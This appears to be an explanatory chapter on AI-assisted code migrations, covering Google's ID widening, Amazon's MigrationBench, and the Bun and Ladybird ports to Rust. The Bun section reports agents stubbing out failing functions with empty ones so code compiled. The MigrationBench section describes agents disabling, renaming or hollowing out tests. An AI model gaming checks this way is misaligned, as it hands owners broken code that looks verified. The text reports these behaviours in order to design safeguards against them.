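A migration adapts existing code to a new language version, library or data type while keeping most of its behaviour the same, so the old program can serve as the oracle. For example, when a shop moves its checkout to a newer version of Java, the owner doesn't have to specify what a customer with $60 of goods and a $15 coupon should pay, because the right price is whatever the old checkout charged.

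Migrations also suit automatic checking because the project often already has regression tests, and because the same kind of edit recurs in hundreds or thousands of files, which justifies building a careful checking process. But tests cover only part of what a program does, and most migrations change something on purpose.

### Wider numbers at Google

Google Ads gives every user, merchant and campaign a numerical ID, and originally stored them in 32 bits. The largest number that fits is 2,147,483,647, and counting past it gives a negative number. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this could cause outages, and that widening the IDs to 64 bits by hand would have taken hundreds of engineer-years. Google had already widened one ID by hand, which took about two years.

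*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that three developers used to move 39 IDs in twelve months. The system starts from an ID's definition and uses an index of Google's code to find every place that refers to it, then every place that refers to those, up to five steps away. The search returns many lines that need no edit and can miss a few that do. Simple rules sort the results. For example, a test that uses 5 as an ID needs an edit, because 5 fits in 32 bits and so doesn't test the wider type. Developers look at whatever the rules can't sort.

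A version of Google's Gemini model then receives each file, with the suspect lines marked and brief instructions in English. The system makes three attempts per file and puts the results through six checks, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. The model returned a complete answer.
2. The edit changes more than spaces and line breaks.
3. The file still parses, and its structure differs from the original.
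4. The model, shown the file before and after, agrees that the edit was necessary.
5. The code builds.
6. The regression tests pass.

The system stops checking an attempt after its first failure, so it doesn't run an hour of tests on a file with a missing bracket. If several attempts pass every check, the system picks one at random. If none do, a developer edits the file by hand.

In the fourth check, a model judges a model's work, but its mistakes do little harm. If it wrongly rejects an edit, a person has to do the work, and if it wrongly accepts one, the build, the tests or the reviewers may still catch the problem.

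One of the three developers inspects each surviving edit, corrects it if necessary, and sends it to the code's owners for a second review. In all, 306 reviewers from 149 teams took part.

### The line that still compiles

Some code needs an edit even though nothing breaks without it. Computers mark a negative number with a 1 in its leftmost bit. Counting from 0 at the right, this is position 31 in a 32-bit number and position 63 in a 64-bit number. Suppose a toy shop gives discontinued toys negative IDs, and its program, written in Java, looks for that bit:

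```java
static boolean bitIsOne(long id, int position) {
    return ((id >> position) & 1) == 1;
}

boolean discontinued = bitIsOne(toy.getToyId(), 31);
```

The function shifts the chosen bit to the right-hand end and checks whether it is 1. It already accepts a 64-bit number, which Java calls a `long`, so the last line still compiles after the shop widens its IDs. But position 31 is now an ordinary part of the number. The ID 3,000,000,000 has a 1 there, so the program treats a toy on sale as discontinued until someone changes the 31 to 63.

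Ziftci and colleagues use a similar example to show why text search is not enough. A search for `getToyId` finds the line, but nothing in the name indicates that the 31 beside it is wrong.

The old tests don't catch the fault either. In 64 bits, -5 still has a 1 in position 31 and 5 still has a 0, so tests with small IDs pass whether or not anyone corrects the line. Google's instructions therefore tell the model to put IDs above 10 billion into the tests, but not every such ID exposes the fault. The example in the instructions, 10,000,000,001, has a 0 in position 31, so a test with that ID would pass on the faulty line. A test with 1,000,000,000,000 would fail because that number has a 1 there. About half of all large IDs have a 1 in that position, so a test with 20 random large IDs would miss the fault less than once in a million runs.

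### How much the model did, and how well

The migrations produced 595 changes:

| Who wrote the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 214 | 36.0% |
| The model, then edited by people | 229 | 38.5% |
| People alone | 152 | 25.5% |

Ziftci and colleagues emphasise that the model generated 74% of the changes, but people then edited more than half of those. The model made 69% of the edits, measured in characters. People had to take over when, for instance, a file was too long for the model, or when the model only reformatted the code or added comments. They also took over when a test was already failing for an unrelated reason, because the sixth check then rejected even a correct edit.

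The developers estimated that the system halved the total time a migration took. They didn't track their hours, and they had helped to shape the system through their feedback, which may have biased them in its favor. The estimate is roughly consistent with the model's share of the edits, but there was no controlled comparison with another method.

Neither Google paper reports how many faults reviewers found or how many reached Google's users. Nikolov and colleagues say that in most cases an engineer had to undo some of the model's edits because they were wrong or unnecessary. Their toolkit forwards only code that passes its unit tests, so these edits had passed. That supports keeping a human reviewer even in a migration, though it is hard to tell how much the reviewer adds without a count of the faults found. Nikolov and colleagues also say that any long-term effect on quality "remains to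 be seen".

For the two largest IDs, Google released the changes gradually and watched for problems. This protects against references the search missed, which reviewers wouldn't see because unedited lines don't appear in any change.

### Migrating tests, dates and old experiments

Google has used the same toolkit for migrations where it is harder to check the new code against the old behaviour. One migration moved old tests from JUnit 3 to JUnit 4, two versions of a common Java testing library. In three months, the model updated 5,359 files and more than 149,000 lines, and about 87% of the code it wrote was committed unchanged. Reviewers were the bottleneck, so the team limited how many changes it generated each week.

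In Google's migration from JUnit 3 to JUnit 4, the tests are the code being changed, so a passing test is weaker evidence than usual. JUnit 3 runs every test method whose name begins with "test", while JUnit 4 normally runs only methods marked `@Test`. If the model omits one of these annotations in a file with several tests, the file still compiles and the other tests pass, but the unmarked test no longer runs. Google instructs the model to add the annotations. A team can also compare the number of tests that run before and after the migration, or introduce a bug into the program and confirm that the new test fails as the old one did.

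Another migration replaced Joda-Time, an older Java library for dates and times, with Java's own. Many of the replacements are direct, but the old library's `Interval`, a span between two moments, has no exact equivalent. Google substitutes a general-purpose range, which can include or exclude either end. An `Interval` includes its start and excludes its end, so Google instructs the model to make the range do the same. If the range included its end, a discount that expires at midnight would also apply to an order placed exactly at midnight. As with `>` and `>=` in the handling fee, only a test at the boundary would catch this error.

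Technical leads estimated that the model saved about 89% of the time this work takes by hand. They made the estimate while the migration was still under way, and it covers only small groups of connected files. Larger groups needed careful ordering and coordination with reviewers.

Google also uses the model to clean up code after experiments. Its programs contain thousands of switches, called flags, that turn trial features on or off. When a trial ends, someone has to delete the flag, the code for the losing option and the tests of that option. The model correctly deletes tests that set the flag to a value it can no longer have. Tests that involve several flags at once are harder for the model and, Nikolov and colleagues note, for people too. A gate that forbids deleting tests would prevent this cleanup, so someone has to decide which deletions are legitimate.

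### Amazon's definition of a successful upgrade

Researchers at Amazon have written down what an agent must do for a migration to count as successful. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MigrationBench*, collected 5,102 public projects written for Java 8, a version from 2014, and asked agents to move them to Java 17. Every project had to build and pass its own tests beforehand. The agent succeeds only if the result meets four requirements:

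| Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The project builds and passes all its tests on Java 17 | Broken code |
| The compiled files are in Java 17's format | An agent that leaves the project on Java 8 |
| The test methods have the same names as before | Tests that the agent renamed, disabled or removed |
| At least as many tests run as before | Tests that the agent switched off in the project's settings |

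For what Liu and colleagues call a maximal migration, the agent must also update the project's outside libraries to their latest major versions.

The researchers tested agents on 300 of the larger and harder projects. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have surpassed, met the four requirements on 71.7% of them. When the only requirement was that the code compile for Java 17, the figure rose to 97.7%. The difference is 78 projects, so a team that relied on the compiler alone would have accepted many migrations that fail the project's tests.

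The four requirements still leave gaps. An agent can keep a test's name but delete the line that checks the result, and the test will run and pass. Many projects also have very few tests. The median across the full collection is two test cases, and the median size is about 2,000 lines of code. Liu and colleagues had already set aside another 4,814 projects, nearly half of those that had passed their other filters, because they had no tests. They acknowledge that a line that no test runs is in effect only compiled.

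In every migration, the old program shows how the new code should behave, but often nobody has recorded that behaviour in tests. A team with few tests can still use differential testing, which runs both programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. It can also have a model write regression tests from the old program's output. These tests are useful here because the aim is to preserve behaviour, including bugs.

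Updating the libraries as well was much harder. The basic agent did so on only 15.3% of the projects. It succeeded on 45.7% when explicitly asked to update them, and on 53.3% when it could also look up the current version numbers. OpenRewrite, a rule-based tool that uses no language model, succeeded on 2%. A combined method, in which a fixed program updated the version numbers and the agent repaired whatever broke, matched the best result with 11% fewer calls to the model.

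Google's engineers reached a similar conclusion and mostly use conventional tools to find the places that need editing and to check the results, keeping the model for writing the edits. The conventional tools are cheaper than the model, and their results don't change when someone rewords an instruction.

Amazon also offers a migration tool to other companies. Nikolov and colleagues cite a 2024 study of its users, *Evaluating Human-AI Partnership for LLM-based Code Migration*, which explored letting them correct the model's work at intermediate steps. An early correction can save a lot of work, since a misunderstanding about one library may otherwise spread to every file that uses it.

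### Bun: a million lines in eleven days

In 2026, programmers also used agents to translate large programs into another language. Sumner wrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, in Zig. Programmers manage memory themselves in Zig, and Bun suffered from crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause such faults. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used about 64 copies of Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in May. The work took eleven days and would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works at Anthropic, which sells Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

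Sumner had the agents translate the code almost line by line, without trying to improve its design, so that anyone could check the two versions side by side. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and run against the finished program, so the same tests worked for both versions. On one version of Linux, the test suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner confirmed before the merge that the tests were really running, and he said that none were skipped or deleted.

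The agents took shortcuts here as well. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones that compiled but did nothing. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and says the problem went away within hours.

Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. In one case, the new code called another library to close a connection, then immediately freed the connection's memory. The library doesn't close connections until a moment later, so it would have used the freed memory. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but a reviewer caught the error before the merge.

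Sumner couldn't read a million new lines himself. He read a good deal of the Rust code alongside the Zig code. For the rest, he checked whether the reviewing agents were catching the differences they should.

### Nineteen regressions

By 8 July, nearly two months after the merge, the team knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A simplified version of one such line is:

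```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected);
```

The line adds a file to a list and checks that it landed in the right position. In Zig, the equivalent line runs in every version of the program. In Rust, the compiler keeps `debug_assert!` in the debug version that programmers use for development but leaves it out of the release version that users get. The debug version therefore worked, but the release version never added the file, and a feature that updates web pages during development broke for some projects. Reading the Zig and Rust code side by side is unlikely to catch this mistake, because the lines match.

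Another regression came from a placeholder value that nobody replaced. The old program stored long filenames in blocks of 2,048. An agent set the new one to use blocks of 64 and marked the number as temporary in a comment. This cut the maximum number of filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The lower limit also triggered a bug that the agents had faithfully copied from the old Zig code.

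A test can also fail because the new code handles input that the old code could not. One of Bun's tests checks that the program reports an error when a settings file contains 25,000 nested tables, because the old version ran out of memory on such files. The Rust version uses less memory per level and read the file successfully, so the test failed. Comparing the new program with the old one can show that behaviour has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change is bad.

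After the merge, the team began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, which read code and settings files. The fuzzers have run them 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed fixes. Comparing the Zig and Rust parsers' output on the same generated files could also have revealed wrong results that don't cause a crash.

The new version has been used heavily, because Claude Code has run on it since 17 June. Willison found its version number in his own copy of Claude Code before Bun's team had officially released it. Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed" the switch, which is good evidence against frequent crashes but weaker evidence against subtle defects. There are 19 known regressions in about 780,000 lines of Rust, or about one per 41,000 lines. That rate is low but likely to rise as more people use the program.

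### Ladybird: comparing every instruction

Ladybird, a new web browser, used a stricter oracle for a smaller port. Its JavaScript engine translates a web page's code into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, which it then runs. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes how Kling, the project's founder, moved the translator from C++ to Rust in about two weeks with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He decided what to port and in what order, steered the agents with hundreds of short prompts, and then had several different models look for mistakes.

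From the start, Kling required the new translator to produce bytecode that was byte-for-byte identical to the old one's. The port included a mode that runs both translators on the same code and stops the program if their output differs. Kling browsed the web in this mode, so every page he visited tested the new translator without anyone having to write down the expected output.

| | Bun | Ladybird's translator |
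|---|---|---|
| Languages | Zig to Rust | C++ to Rust |
| New code | About 1 million lines | About 25,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | About two weeks |
| Tests | 60,624 | 65,359 |
| Main comparison with the old version | Same tests | Same tests and identical output |
| Regressions reported by the developer | 19 after the merge | None at the announcement |

On 23 February, Kling announced that the port had caused no regressions in either of its two test suites. Two days later, he fixed a crash in the port. A JavaScript engine regularly frees memory that the program no longer needs. In two places, the new code did not postpone this while it was still working, so the engine could free data that the code was about to use. Comparing bytecode can't reliably reveal this fault, because the bytecode may be correct and the crash depends on when the engine frees the memory.

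On 1 March, Kling (2026) recorded a gap in the comparison. To save time, the engine translates most functions only when a page first calls them, and the comparison had covered the top level of each script but not the bodies of these functions. The ordinary tests had partly checked the functions by running them, but the lockstep browsing had shown much less than it seemed to. Kling extended the comparison to them the same day. Planting a deliberate error inside one of these functions would have exposed the gap at once, because the comparison would have missed it.

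On 19 March, he removed the comparison and the old C++ parser, on the grounds that testing had extensively validated the new version. The removal deleted roughly 20,000 lines, according to the project's March report (Ladybird, 2026). Keeping two versions in step takes work every time someone adds a feature, so few projects would do it for long. But removing the old parser also meant losing the team's best oracle for testing the new one. On 31 March, a contributor fixed a crash that occurred when Rust code passed an empty string to C++ code, which had happened when the browser opened Ladybird's own GitHub page. The bug may not date from the original port, because the team had moved other parts of the engine to Rust by then.

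In April, Kling found that some of the engine's tests had wrong source code positions as their expected results. He fixed an error in the translator and then corrected the tests.

Ladybird's better record at the announcement doesn't show that its method was better than Bun's. Kling deliberately started with a part of the browser that is fairly self-contained and has thorough tests. It turns text into a list of instructions, and the same text should always produce the same list. Because Bun reads files, communicates with other computers and starts other programs, much of its behavior depends on timing, and two correct versions may behave differently. Kling's closer supervision may have helped too, but 25,000 lines are far easier to supervise than a million.

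Kling has since become stricter about who may change the browser. In a June post that Willison quotes, he wrote that the people who introduce changes must be the ones who decide that the changes belong and who will answer for the consequences.

### What carries over to new features

A new feature has no old version to supply the right answer, but much of the program around it does. Take the shop's move from waiving its $3 fee at $100 after discounts to waiving it at $50 before them. The team runs some orders through the old program and through an agent's new version, which wrongly applies the $50 limit after discounts:

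| Order | Old price | Right new price | Agent's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 of goods | $43 | $43 | $43 |
| $80 of goods | $83 | $80 | $80 |
| $60 of goods, $15 coupon | $48 | $45 | $48 |
| $120 of goods | $120 | $120 | $120 |

The old program gives the correct price for the $40 and $120 orders, and for every other order that the new rule shouldn't affect, so the team can check thousands of these automatically. But a list of differences between the two versions would contain only the $80 order. Like Meta's tests for a single change, it would miss the $60 order, whose price should have changed and didn't. The owner has to specify which orders should become cheaper.

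Much of Google's process doesn't depend on having an old version of the code. A team building a new feature can run quick checks first, discard failed attempts, and hand the task to a person when every attempt fails. It can limit its agents' output to what reviewers can read, and release a risky change to a few users first. Amazon's guards against missing tests also work for new features, as long as someone can approve deleting a test when the owner has dropped a requirement.

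Teams can also limit how much of a change lacks an oracle. In the 900-line change to the shop's code, 860 lines renamed a field or moved a module and should not have altered any price. If the author merges those lines first, the team can replay a month of old orders and require every total to match to the cent. The replay would miss the misleading name `subtotal`, but someone would need to ask the owner for the right answer on only the remaining 40 lines.
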